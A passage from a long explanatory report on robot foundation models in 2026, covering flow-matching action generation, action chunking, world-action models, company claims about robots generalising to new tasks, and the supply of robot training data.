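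- *X* is the noisy trajectory that results.
- *o* is the observation, meaning the images, the instruction and the joint angles.
- θ stands for the network's weights, which training adjusts to make *L* smaller.
- *v* is the network's prediction, with one number for every number in the trajectory.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared errors, and E is the average over recordings, noise and values of τ.

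The target is *A* − ε because the mixture travels in a straight line from ε to *A* as τ goes from 0 to 1, and *A* − ε is its rate of change. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − *A*, but the way they generate movements requires the opposite sign.)

To produce a new trajectory, the model starts with random numbers and takes ten steps. At each step it predicts *v*, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds the result to the current numbers. For example, suppose one number in the correct trajectory is 3 and its random starting value is −1. The correct *v* is 3 − (−1) = 4, so each step adds 0.4, and after ten steps the number is 3. With a real robot, all 700 numbers change together. The trajectory is at first a meaningless jitter, then a rough reach towards the cup, and finally a smooth one.

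People pick up cups in different ways, which can cause problems for a network that predicts the trajectory in one go. If half the recordings show the robot grasping the handle and half show it grasping the rim, a network trained to minimise the squared error will predict the average and may send the gripper between the two. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the handle and others to the rim. Tokens can also represent both options, because the model can give a high probability to two separate bins.

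Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the current default in the leading systems, but direct prediction works well when the task is narrow. OpenVLA-OFT, a recipe that predicts continuous numbers in a single pass, raised an older token-based VLA's average score on the simulated benchmark LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1%. It also generated movements 26 times as fast. The recipe changed several parts of the model together, so the gain doesn't show that continuous numbers are better than tokens.

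### Planning several movements ahead

In action chunking, a model outputs several future movements at a time. π0 outputs chunks of 50 movements, enough for one second on its faster robots.

A slow model needs chunks to keep the robot moving. On a consumer graphics card, π0 takes 73 milliseconds to process the images and generate a chunk, but a robot that receives 50 commands per second needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. If π0 planned only one movement at a time, the robot would have to wait between movements. The robot needs at least four movements ready to cover π0's computing time, and would need more with a slower model.

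Chunks also reduce the number of decisions that can go wrong. Each small error may put the robot in a position slightly different from any in its training data, which makes the next error more likely. At 50 commands per second, five minutes of work takes 15,000 commands. π0 carries out 25 commands from each chunk before it replaces the rest, so it makes 600 decisions instead of 15,000.

The drawback is a slower reaction to surprises. If the cup slips just after the camera takes a picture, π0 doesn't process another picture for half a second, and then it needs 73 milliseconds to plan a response. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives 100 milliseconds as the limit for real-time robotics. π0's computing time is within that limit, but its full reaction can take about 570 milliseconds.

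Switching between chunks can also cause problems. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), a model predicts ten movements, and the robot carries out five before it switches to a new chunk. If the old chunk was heading for the cup's handle and the new one heads for the rim, the arm may jerk. Computing delays make this worse, because the arm keeps moving after the camera takes the picture that the new chunk is based on. Black and colleagues found that averaging overlapping chunks to smooth the switch hurt performance.

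### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

Larger vision-language models tend to understand more but take longer to run, so some designs use separate networks for understanding and movement. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a slow vision-language model interprets the scene and passes its internal results, which are lists of numbers, to a faster module that generates the movements. Engineers train the two together. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics runs its vision-language model in the cloud, while the part that generates movements runs on the robot itself.

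Other designs pass on something a person could read. In Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot, a vision-language model breaks a request such as "clean up after breakfast" into short instructions, such as "put the cup in the sink", and π0 carries them out. The user can interrupt with a correction, and the next instruction takes it into account. In HAMSTER, the slow model instead draws a path for the gripper on the camera image.

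The slow model can also provide a memory. Most VLAs respond only to the current images, so a robot that has closed a cupboard may have no record of what was inside. MemER, another two-part design, saves selected images as it works and can handle tasks that require several minutes of memory.

The π0 experiments suggest that better planning alone can improve results. π0 did significantly better at jobs such as clearing a table when a human expert gave it one short instruction at a time instead of only the overall task. Instructions from a vision-language model also helped, though less. π0's motor skills were the same in every case, but each result is an average of only ten trials per task.

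However, a planner can't make up for a missing skill. If the fast model has never learned to turn a tap, telling it to do so won't help much. The slow model's mistakes also pass to the fast one, which may carry out the movement well but put the wrong cup in the sink.

### World-action models

A world-action model predicts how the scene will change as well as which action to take. For the cup, it might generate a short video of the gripper closing around the handle and lifting, along with the movements needed to do this. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) covers models that generate both together and models that predict the future first and then work out the actions.

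DreamZero, which a team at NVIDIA presented in February 2026, generates both together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, express the task as a product of two probabilities:

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | past, video)

Here "past" includes the earlier camera images, the instruction and the positions of the joints. The first factor is the probability of a particular future given the past, and the second is the probability of particular actions given that future. A single network learns both, using the same kind of flow-matching loss as π0 but applied to video and actions together. After the robot carries out a chunk of actions, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in the predicted video don't build up.

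Ye and colleagues prefer this design because of what the model learns before it is trained on robot data. They started with a video generator trained on web video, in which every pair of successive frames contains some information about how things move. A VLA starts from still pictures. In their example, a VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it recognises her and has already learned to move cans, but it will fail to untie a shoelace if untying wasn't in its robot data. *World Pilot* (2026) similarly argues that models can learn about contact between objects from video in a way they cannot from captioned images.

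In NVIDIA's own tests in unfamiliar places, DreamZero completed an average of 62.2% of the steps in tasks it had trained on, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. Most of its failures began with a wrong prediction in the video, which the robot then followed closely. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video generation would directly produce better robots.

More recently, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, trained world-action models mostly on video of people, using 50,000 hours of first-person footage of hands at work. They described each hand as a gripper, with three numbers for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far it was open. For most of the footage with finger tracking, they estimated the opening from the distance between thumb and index finger. This lets a robot with two grippers learn from human hands, but it leaves out much of what the fingers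 do. In their own tests, adding human video to a fixed set of robot data raised average success on 20 real tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, without training for those particular tasks.

### Objections to each design

The most practical objection to world-action models is that they need a lot of computing power. The first version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to generate each 1.6-second chunk of movement. The team cut this to 150 milliseconds, but doing so required many software changes and NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre chips. When *Faster-WAM* (2026) compared models on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, three of the world-action models were too large to fit entirely in its memory.

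Much of this effort may go into details that don't matter. A robot moving a cup doesn't need to accurately predict the reflections on the tap. According to *AR-WAM* (2026), early models that predicted every pixel spent capacity on such details. Newer ones predict a compressed description of the scene instead.

A robot may be able to skip generating video of the future while it works and generate only its actions. *Spiking World-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cites a model called Fast-WAM, whose developers found that most of the benefit comes from learning to predict the future during training. But when Ye and colleagues tried skipping the video with DreamZero, it was hardly any faster, because most of the delay came from the size of the network and the number of steps.

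Supporters of world-action models have other complaints about VLAs besides the lack of moving pictures. *World Action Agent* (2026) notes that training a vision-language model to output actions may damage the general understanding that made it useful. One remedy is to keep training it on web data alongside the robot data, which improved RT-2's handling of unfamiliar situations. Another, called knowledge insulation, prevents errors in the new action network from changing the original model's weights. It's also hard to test what a VLA has learned about physics. An engineer can watch the video DreamZero predicts and see where it goes wrong, but a VLA's expectations are only implicit in its weights.

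Comparisons of the two designs have produced different results. Ye and colleagues found that DreamZero handled new places and tasks better than VLAs did. But *OpenWAM* (2026) found that, across a set of benchmarks, world-action models did better in conditions like those in their training data and VLAs did better in unfamiliar ones, with similar overall success rates. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the design. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, while most recent VLAs have three to seven billion, and the models compared in *OpenWAM* had different training data. *OpenWAM* also concludes that enough varied data can make up for the weakness of either design.

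The two designs can also work together. In an experiment from *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a VLA proposed eight sets of movements, and a separate model predicted the result of each and chose the best. This raised success from 65% to 77% across sixteen tasks. With entirely new objects or motions, success stayed near zero because none of the eight proposals was good. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a VLA from 2026, also uses a small world model to generate pictures of the result it should aim for. The distinction between the two designs is therefore becoming less important than the data used to train them.

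### What robots inherit from general AI

About 3 billion of π0's 3.3 billion parameters belong to PaliGemma, an existing vision-language model. Only the action expert, with 300 million parameters, was trained from scratch. DreamZero likewise added very little to an existing video generator. Robotics therefore gets much of its ability to recognise objects, understand instructions and predict scenes from work that others have already paid for. Black and colleagues note that their method would work with any vision-language model, so a robotics company could replace PaliGemma when a better one became available.

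However, a robot can't easily use the best models. Black and colleagues chose PaliGemma partly because it was small enough to run quickly. The largest general models are more useful as slow planners, or for tasks in which the robot can wait between movements, as the arms tested by Leet and colleagues could.

The rest has to come from physical experience. After its general training, π0 still needed between 5 and more than 100 hours of recordings to specialise in a particular task. These recordings show how a particular arm responds to commands and how hard its gripper closes. Recordings of mistakes are useful too, because a model trained only on perfect demonstrations doesn't learn how to recover from, say, dropping a cup. Videos of people show movement, but they don't directly record force, and human hands differ from the robot's.

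If only general models improved, robots would probably get better at choosing the right cup, following complicated requests and planning long chores, but they might still drop the cup nearly as often. RT-2 was likewise no better than its much smaller predecessor at the tasks both had been trained on.

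## Can robots now do tasks they were not trained on?

Companies announced many new robot abilities during 2026, and the announcements often mix claims that need different evidence. Suppose a robot folds shirts with a 99% success rate. If engineers fine-tuned its policy on an hour of shirt folding, this shows that the robot is reliable at a task it has practised. If its training data contained no folding, this is zero-shot success on a new task. If the data contained plenty of folding, but only by other kinds of robot, this shows that the skill has transferred to a new body.

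The owner of a packing line wants reliability and can easily supply an hour of recordings, while a household wants a robot that can work in a kitchen nobody has recorded. The ability to do new tasks probably matters most to whether robots are about to catch up, because a robot that needs fresh recordings for every job can take on new jobs only as fast as people can make the recordings.

### Reliability at practised tasks

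Toyota Research Institute ran an unusually careful comparison of policies with and without pretraining, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its researchers pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, combining public data with their own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on individual tasks and compared these with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The comparison took 1,800 trials on real robots and many more in simulation.

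Each policy made 50 attempts at each real task in each set of conditions. Before an attempt, a staff member arranged the objects to match a reference image laid over the live camera image. Every policy started from that arrangement, in random order, and the person scoring the attempt didn't know which policy was in control. Other staff later rescored about 27% of the attempts and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those.

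The team chose tasks that policies would complete about half the time, because a task every policy can do doesn't show which is better. The differences between policies are therefore more informative than the success rates.

The fine-tuned models did better on average than the single-task policies on tasks from the pretraining data, both in simulation and on real robots. The advantage was statistically clear in only 3 of 16 simulated tasks under ordinary conditions, but in 10 of 16 when the team changed the conditions from those in the training data. Pretraining seems to have made the policies more robust without making them much better under familiar conditions.

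Pretraining also reduced the amount of training data needed for a new task. The fine-tuned model sometimes completed one such task, setting a breakfast table, which the policy trained from scratch never did. A version fine-tuned on only 15% of the demonstrations outperformed the from-scratch policy trained on all of them. Across five complex simulated tasks, a fine-tuned model needed less than 30% of the data to match a policy trained from scratch.

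Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was much less useful. On real tasks it had seen in training, it was statistically indistinguishable from the single-task policies in five of eight comparisons and worse in the other three. The team didn't test it on the new tasks, where they expected it to fail. After the tests, they found an error in how they had scaled the training data, which may have hurt the model's performance. Even with fine-tuning, the robot failed to move from its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts at one simulated task, turning a cup upside down.

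In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist reported much higher success rates for its model GEN-1 than for its previous model, GEN-0, or a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining. The company had pretrained GEN-1 on half a million hours of recordings of people wearing sensors, with no robot data. It then fine-tuned the model on about an hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
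|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The improvement from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because the two versions of GEN-0 differ in little else. The improvement from 64% to 99% has several possible causes, because GEN-1 also uses more data and computing power, reinforcement learning (in which the robot practises and learns from the outcome), corrections from people, and new ways of running the model.

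Generalist measured these results itself and doesn't report how many attempts the percentages are based on. It does describe long runs without human intervention: 86 T-shirts, more than 200 vacuum cleaners and more than 1,800 packed blocks. A robot that failed once in every hundred attempts would get through 200 in a row about 13% of the time and 1,800 in a row essentially never. So either block packing fails far less than 1% of the time, or a run "without intervention" can include failures that the robot corrected or moved on from. Generalist also acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, so the published tasks are the ones that succeeded.

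GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 each took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. Together with the success rates, this speed would make the robot useful on a real packing line.

The same approach succeeds less often on more awkward tasks. In Physical Intelligence's Robot Olympics, policies fine-tuned on chores such as turning a sock inside-out succeeded in 52% of attempts. Socks are harder to control than boxes, and some of the chores have many steps, so the difference between 52% and 99% is probably due more to the tasks than to the companies.

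High reliability after fine-tuning may be weak evidence that a model is general. Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, the announcement of a rival model, cites experiments in which policies trained from scratch matched the best performance of a fine-tuned foundation model once they had enough data from the task. Toyota's researchers similarly suggest that models with less pretraining may be good enough when there are plenty of task recordings. With enough task data, engineers can therefore reach a high success rate with or without extensive pretraining. Pretraining lowers the cost, which matters commercially, but evidence of generality has to come from tests that include something new to the model.

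### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Figure's 56% success rate at familiar chores in 30 new homes seems to have depended heavily on pretraining. The company says that without pretraining, the same model, Helix 2.5, finished the whole task in only 9% of trials. The effect is larger than Toyota's researchers found on most of their tasks, but it fits their finding that pretraining helps most when conditions change.

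A new home also tests whether a robot follows its instructions. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, tested Physical Intelligence's 2026 model of the same name in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions, such as putting items away or wiping up a spill. The model followed a much larger share of the instructions than the company's two previous models.

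The team also tested instructions that reversed what the robot did in its training data, where dishes went into a tub and rubbish went into the bin. When told to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin, the older models tended to ignore the instruction and sort the items as usual, while π0.7 mostly followed it. A robot that appears to understand "put the plate in the tub" in a demonstration may therefore be doing what it always does when it sees a plate.

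### Tasks that nobody recorded

Companies often describe a robot's performance as "out of the box", meaning they did no fine-tuning for the task, though the task may still have been in the training data. π0.7 makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes out of the box, about as well as earlier versions that Physical Intelligence had tuned for each job separately. It also matches fine-tuned policies on some of the Robot Olympics chores, including the peanut butter sandwich. This is progress, since one model now does the work of many, but its training data covered these tasks and even included recordings of the specialised versions at work.

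Part of the improvement came from labelling. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. This let the model learn from clumsy recordings without imitating them, and at test time the team asked it for quality 5 and no mistakes. Without these labels, adding lower-quality laundry recordings could make the model worse.

For the harder test, the team chose short tasks for which it had deliberately collected no robot data. π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan. Ai and colleagues put its success rate at 60–80% on tasks that were unseen or new to a particular robot, and often above 90% on tasks it had seen. They give few exact figures for individual tasks and rarely say how many times the robot tried each one.

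Longer new tasks needed human help. Asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer didn't work, because the job has several stages and can take up to five minutes. Instead, a person coached the robot one step at a time, telling it to open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, and so on. With coaching it could load the air fryer, empty it, and toast a bagel. (Loading earned one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the door, so the robot didn't have to cook anything well.)

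The team then used the coaching sessions to train a separate policy to give the instructions, and the robot did roughly as well with it as with the coach. Nobody teleoperated the robot at any point. The coach supplied the order of the steps for movements π0.7 could already make. Talking a robot through a job takes much less work than recording hundreds of demonstrations, so coaching could make new tasks much easier to add, provided the robot can already do each step.

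It is hard to be sure how new these tasks were. Ai and colleagues point out that their dataset is so large it may include related skills under another name or in the middle of another task. Similar kitchen appliances also appeared in the videos of people and in data from other laboratories. The team argues that this makes little practical difference, because a general robot should recombine skills it already knows.

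That seems right for someone who only wants the robot to put rice in the cooker, but a forecaster also needs to know how far recombination can go. One experiment suggests that the limit depends on how varied the training data is. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. So a robot trained on thousands of kitchen movements may be able to use an unfamiliar appliance but not a screwdriver.

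### Learning from one video

Skild AI's S1, announced in August 2026, takes its instructions from a video instead of a sentence. Someone films a task once, and the robot tries to repeat it. The model's weights don't change, so this is in-context learning, similar to how a chatbot follows a format from an example in the prompt.

Skild trained S1 on demonstrations along with robot recordings of the same task. The two could differ in scene, camera angle or type of body, so the model had to learn what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, because copying the exact movements wouldn't work. In one test, the video showed someone watering a plant with a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water, and it used the cup.

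According to Skild's timeline, staff took about six minutes to record one demonstration of potting a plant, and the robot began the task about five minutes later. Skild says that S1 hadn't trained on this task, or on making pancakes or pour-over coffee, and that such tasks can last ten minutes.

To measure the benefit of video, Skild AI trained two versions of the model on the same data, one instructed by video and the other by language. With 100,000 hours of training data, the video version succeeded at 66% of the steps in unseen tasks and the language version at 9%. On familiar tasks the difference was smaller, and with 1,000 hours of data the language version did better, at 53% against 43%. Skild also fine-tuned the language version on demonstrations of the new tasks. It needed about 380 demonstrations to match the video version's performance with one video, and reached 86% with 2,000.

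The company ran these tests on its own private benchmarks and doesn't give the number of tasks or trials. π0.7 did well on some new tasks from verbal instructions, so the 9% doesn't mean that robots can't do this. π0.7's new tasks were mostly short, while Skild's included long ones and unfamiliar movements such as flipping a pancake. For long tasks, both results show that a brief instruction leaves out too much and that it helps if a person explains or demonstrates the steps.

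Other developers have reported similar results with very little task data. *Robots Acquire Manipulation Skills in Seconds from a Single Human Video* describes a method, HOST, that learned new skills in an average of 29 seconds and succeeded 62% of the time, outperforming a policy fine-tuned on 50 robot demonstrations per task. The Rundown AI reports that Generalist reached a success rate of 83% after ten small updates to a model's weights, using five minutes of data. This is still fine-tuning, but so little that in practice it differs only slightly from prompting with a video.

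The Chinese company X Square reports that its WALL-OSS-1.0 model scored 55.1% across 312 tasks. With so many tasks, the result is less likely to depend on a few flattering examples. However, the same average could come from a robot that completes every task about half the time or from one that always completes half of them and never completes the rest.

### From single steps to whole tasks

A score of 66% per step sounds close to being useful, but most tasks need every step to work. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* steps in a row is

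P = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 66% of the time completes a five-step task about 12.5% of the time (0.66⁵). At 99% per step, it completes a twenty-step task about 82% of the time.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

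Small improvements in a robot's success rate on each step matter far more when that rate is already high. Raising it from 90% to 99% raises success on a twenty-step task from 12% to 82%, so a robot could seem useless for years and then become useful fairly quickly.

Whenever the robot failed a step in Skild's test of S1, a person corrected the failure so that the robot could attempt the next step. This let Skild grade every step, including those late in a task. But as The Rundown AI notes, the resulting score doesn't measure how often S1 finishes a job without help.

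The formula can't be applied too literally to S1 either. Skild says its long tasks involve dozens of steps. If the robot completed each of 24 steps 66% of the time, it would finish the task about once in 21,000 attempts, and Skild would have had little chance of filming a success. The 66% average probably combines some tasks that S1 does well with others it does badly. If S1 completed 95% of steps in half the tasks and 37% in the other half, the average would still be 66%, but the robot would finish a 24-step task of the easier kind about 29% of the time.

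A robot that notices its mistakes and retries can also do better than the formula implies. If it fails a third of its steps but can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 66% to about 88%. It then completes five steps 54% of the time instead of 12.5%. Skild says that S1 often retries, although its 66% may already include some second attempts. Some mistakes, such as dropping a pancake on the floor, can't be retried.

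Errors can instead make later steps harder, as in the LADDER simulations, where a policy's success fell much faster than the formula predicts. A robot may put a cup down successfully but so close to the edge of the counter that the next step knocks it off. These errors can't build up when a person resets the scene after each failure, so Skild's method might make later steps look easier than they would be in an unassisted run.

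Figure's 56% is for whole tasks, so it is much harder to achieve than S1's 66%. If a chore took ten steps, the robot would have to succeed at each step about 94% of the time to complete the whole chore 56% of the time. But Figure's robots had practised their chores. The best evidence for a general household robot would be a large number of complete, unassisted runs at long tasks that were new to the robot, and no company discussed here has published that.

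### Skills that move to another body

In π0.7's best-known test, a robot folded shirts although nobody had recorded that kind of robot folding anything. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on a pair of light tabletop arms. For the test, it used two UR5e arms, an industrial model that is longer, much heavier and harder to steer precisely. π0.7 folded the shirts in 80% of attempts.

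For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced teleoperators to fold shirts with the UR5e arms. They averaged 375 hours of experience with various robots, including the light arms, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. With three attempts each and no practice, they succeeded 80.6% of the time. They also completed slightly more of the task on average than the model did, 90.9% compared with 85.6%.

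People using the lighter robot's small arms usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead grasped from directly above, which suits the way the larger arms are mounted, so it was not just replaying movements from the lighter robot. It did considerably better when given generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

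The robot's result is less impressive than the comparison with people suggests. The teleoperators were controlling unfamiliar machines, and Generalist notes that teleoperation usually involves delays, poor visibility and a lack of force feedback. People using their own hands would almost never fail to fold a shirt. Each shirt also began flat on the table, so the robot did not have to pull it from a heap and spread it out.

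The sample is also small. Ten people with three attempts each make 30 trials, but no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so either the rate or the number of trials must be slightly wrong. With about 24 successes in 30, the teleoperators' true success rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%, so π0.7 may be noticeably better or worse than they were.

π0.7 had also already learned how UR5e arms move, because Physical Intelligence had used them to record other tasks, such as putting a pouch in a backpack. Only the combination of this robot and this task was new. This kind of transfer is still very useful, because a company could record difficult skills on cheap, light arms that people can control easily, then use those skills on industrial arms that can lift more.

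This kind of transfer depends on how different the two robots are. π0.7 and its two predecessors all managed to set a table on the robot under test when several types of robot had supplied data for that task. On tasks recorded only on the UR5e and tested on the smaller arms, π0.5 did very poorly, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. The hardest of the simpler tasks was putting shirts in a bag with a single UR5e arm, after training on a robot that used one of its arms to hold the bag open. π0.7 did far better at this than either predecessor.

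All the arms in these tests had grippers with two parallel jaws, so the tests don't show that a skill can move from a gripper to a five-fingered hand. Generalist's GEN-1 goes further in one respect, because its pretraining used no robot data, but it still needs an hour of data from the robot it will control. Skild has shown a walking robot adapting when its limbs break. According to The Robot Report, that demonstration used an earlier model, and the company hasn't yet had time to scale S1 to humanoids.

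### Independent comparisons

Nearly all the 2026 results come from the companies that make the models. They choose the tasks, decide what counts as success and can leave out whatever didn't work, so an outside test would help even if every published number is accurate.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) is a method for running such tests at many sites. Laboratories usually compare policies by recreating the same tasks as exactly as possible, which is slow and covers few situations. For RoboArena, people at seven academic institutions compared pairs of policies in their own surroundings, using the same type of robot. An awkward object or bad lighting affects both policies in a pair, so the sites don't need to set identical tasks. The wins and losses then produce an overall ranking, much as they do for chess players.

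The team collected more than 600 paired comparisons of seven general-purpose policies and found that the resulting ranking was more accurate than one from conventional tests at a single site. If the testers spread the comparisons evenly, each of the 21 possible pairs was compared about 29 times. That is enough to tell a good policy from a bad one, but not to rank two that are nearly equal.

RoboArena's 2025 results can't confirm the figures for GEN-1, π0.7, S1 or Helix 2.5, because those models came out later. A ranking also doesn't show how reliable the winner is, since a policy that succeeds at 30% of tasks will beat one that succeeds at 10% and still be too unreliable to use in a kitchen. All the sites used one type of robot, so the tests cover new places and tasks but not new types of robot. The project isn't entirely separate from the industry, because Karl Pertsch worked on both RoboArena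 and the π0.7 paper.

Toyota's study is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a pretrained model learns a new task from less data and copes better when conditions change. The institute tested its own models, but blind scoring and random order left little room for favouritism. The results agree with Generalist's and Figure's claims about the direction of the effect, but they don't support a number as high as 99%, and Toyota's model without fine-tuning was far weaker than π0.7 appears to be. This doesn't contradict the newer claims, because Toyota's model is older and has far less training data than GEN-1 or S1.

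Other developers have reported lower zero-shot scores. In NVIDIA's DreamZero comparison, the best VLA scored 27.4%. NVIDIA had an incentive to favor DreamZero and may not have run the competing models at their best, but Ma and colleagues reported only 30.5% for their own model. Physical Intelligence's 60–80% could reflect a better model, easier tasks or both, and finding out which would require testing several models on the same new tasks.

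In the meantime, a buyer can't rely on a ranking or a company average. The Rundown AI recommends counting complete runs and human interventions where the robot will work. For a household robot, that would mean asking it to do a task its maker had never recorded, with nobody in the room to help.

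## Is there enough data to train general-purpose robots?

A robot is more likely to manage a task missing from its training data if it has learned from many different tasks. Language models got that variety from text on the web, but no comparable store of robot movements exists. A robot's control policy learns by matching camera images with the joint and gripper movements made at the same moment, and hardly anyone used to record those movements. A cooking video shows a hand turning on a tap, but not how far each joint turned or how hard the fingers pressed. People handle objects every day, "but the data is not recorded", as the roboticist Hao-Shu Fang put it in Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*.

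Roboticists therefore have to make their own data. Karl Pertsch told Davison that in 2023 the largest datasets used in research held a few tens of hours of recordings. Pertsch helped organise Open X-Embodiment, for which 21 institutions pooled about 2,000 hours of recordings from 22 robot platforms. For one part of it, DROID, 50 people on three continents recorded robots in realistic places such as students' homes. The largest collections are now hundreds of times bigger than Open X-Embodiment, but it is unclear how much data robots need.

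### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the shortage of robot training data in a 2025 *Science Robotics* article, *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics*. He expressed it as the roughly 100,000 years a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. A calculation with round figures gives a similar result. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take about 89,000 years to read at 240 words a minute, day and night.

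Generalist trained GEN-1 on half a million hours of recordings, or about 57 years of continuous activity. Language models have had about 1,750 times as much data by this measure.

The comparison assumes that an hour of reading is about as useful for training as an hour of recording. An hour of reading covers about 19,000 tokens. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 images, and a robot dataset also gives the position of each hand or gripper in every frame. The recording contains far more numbers, but most are redundant, because each frame is nearly identical to the last and a robot learns less from the thousandth towel demonstration than from the first.

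The comparison also assumes that robots need as much experience as language models do. By the age of 18, a person has been awake for about 105,000 hours and can usually cook and fold laundry, so half a million hours would be plenty for a machine that learned as efficiently as people do. Robots learn less efficiently, and nobody knows how much less. Finally, the comparison assumes that robots start from nothing, but a vision-language-action model starts with much of what another model learned from the web. The ratio of 1,750 is therefore a poor estimate of how much more data robots need.

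Even if the gap is literally 100,000 years of data, it could close within decades. In November 2025 Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings, with more than 10,000 new hours arriving each week. About five months later the company had half a million hours, roughly what that pace would produce. Collecting 100,000 years of data would take nearly 1,700 years at a constant 10,000 hours a week, but about ten if the weekly rate doubled every year.

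Generalist AI titled a section of its announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Whether that is right depends on what the recordings contain and how much robots improve when trained on more hours of them.

### Where the data come from

Robot developers draw on five main sources. The table ranks their costs only roughly.

| Source | Cost of an hour | Scale so far | What it leaves out |
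|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High, since it takes a robot and an operator | Tens of thousands of hours in a typical large collection | Variety of places and tasks |
| Wearable or handheld grippers | Moderate, since it takes a device and a person | Half a million hours | How the robot's own arms move |
| First-person human video | Low to record, with further work to make it usable | Around a million hours | Forces, and the robot's body |
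| Simulation | Very low once someone has built the scene | Limited mainly by computing power | Accurate friction, bending and contact |
| Deployed robots | Low, because customers pay for the work | Small, but potentially the largest | Tasks that robots can't yet do well enough to sell |

Teleoperation records the series of commands that a policy has to produce for a particular robot, and it can also record touch. Fang's dataset RH20T has more than 110,000 robot sequences with force readings and sound, covering about 150 tasks such as plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables. But the work is slow. For a 100-task benchmark, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting 150 recordings of each task on each type of robot, keeping the best 130, and having people check the videos. Scale AI, which benefits if developers think they need more of the data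 it sells, told Davison that it had gathered more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in a year, using both teleoperators and robots working by themselves.

Handheld grippers let people collect training data without a robot. A person does ordinary jobs with a gripper that has a camera on it and records its own path. The Chinese company Xiaomi used this method to collect more than 100,000 hours of recordings in homes, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). A vision-language model then described all the recordings in about two weeks, a task that would have been too laborious for people. But a person's arm can reach places that a robot's can't, and the recordings don't show how the robot's motors respond. Xiaomi therefore trained its robot model further on about 10,000 hours of other data, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots.

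First-person video needs even less equipment, but much of it is unusable. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours and kept 50,000 after removing passages where the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or nobody was doing anything. The video was also more useful when they had estimates of how the hands moved. In a test with 1,000 hours of video, a model that learned only to predict the next images later succeeded at 13.0% of simulated robot tasks against new backgrounds. A model that also learned to predict hand movements for about half of the video reached 34.8%. So someone has to estimate the movements in the web's huge supply of video before it becomes robot data, and those estimates contain errors.

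In a simulator, a script that knows the exact position of every object can produce thousands of successful demonstrations unattended, varying the lighting, textures and clutter each time. Results on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, suggest that this variety helps. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 46% of trials in randomised scenes after training only on plain ones, according to leaderboard results cited by Ma and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on 500 randomised demonstrations per task as well as 50 plain ones, it succeeded in 76.8%. Other differences in training may explain some of the gain. Both tests also took place in simulation, so they don't show how much of it would carry over to a real robot. Simulated data are probably most useful for teaching a policy to ignore changes in appearance, such as a new tablecloth, and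 least useful for teaching it how flexible objects such as cables bend.

Pertsch expects robot data to become much cheaper once robots can collect it while doing paid work. At 16 hours a day, 150,000 robots would record 100,000 years of activity in a year. Goldberg also proposes collecting data this way, using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell so that they can then gather the data that learning requires. But a robot in an industrial laundry mostly records itself handling towels. Companies will put robots where they already work well, which is where robots learn least from new recordings.

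### How scaling laws work

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts error or success from the amount of data, computing power or model size. For data and error, it usually has this form:

*L*(*D*) = *L*∞ + (*D*c / *D*)^α

- *L* is the model's error on recordings that it hasn't trained on.
- *D* is the amount of training data, such as the number of hours.
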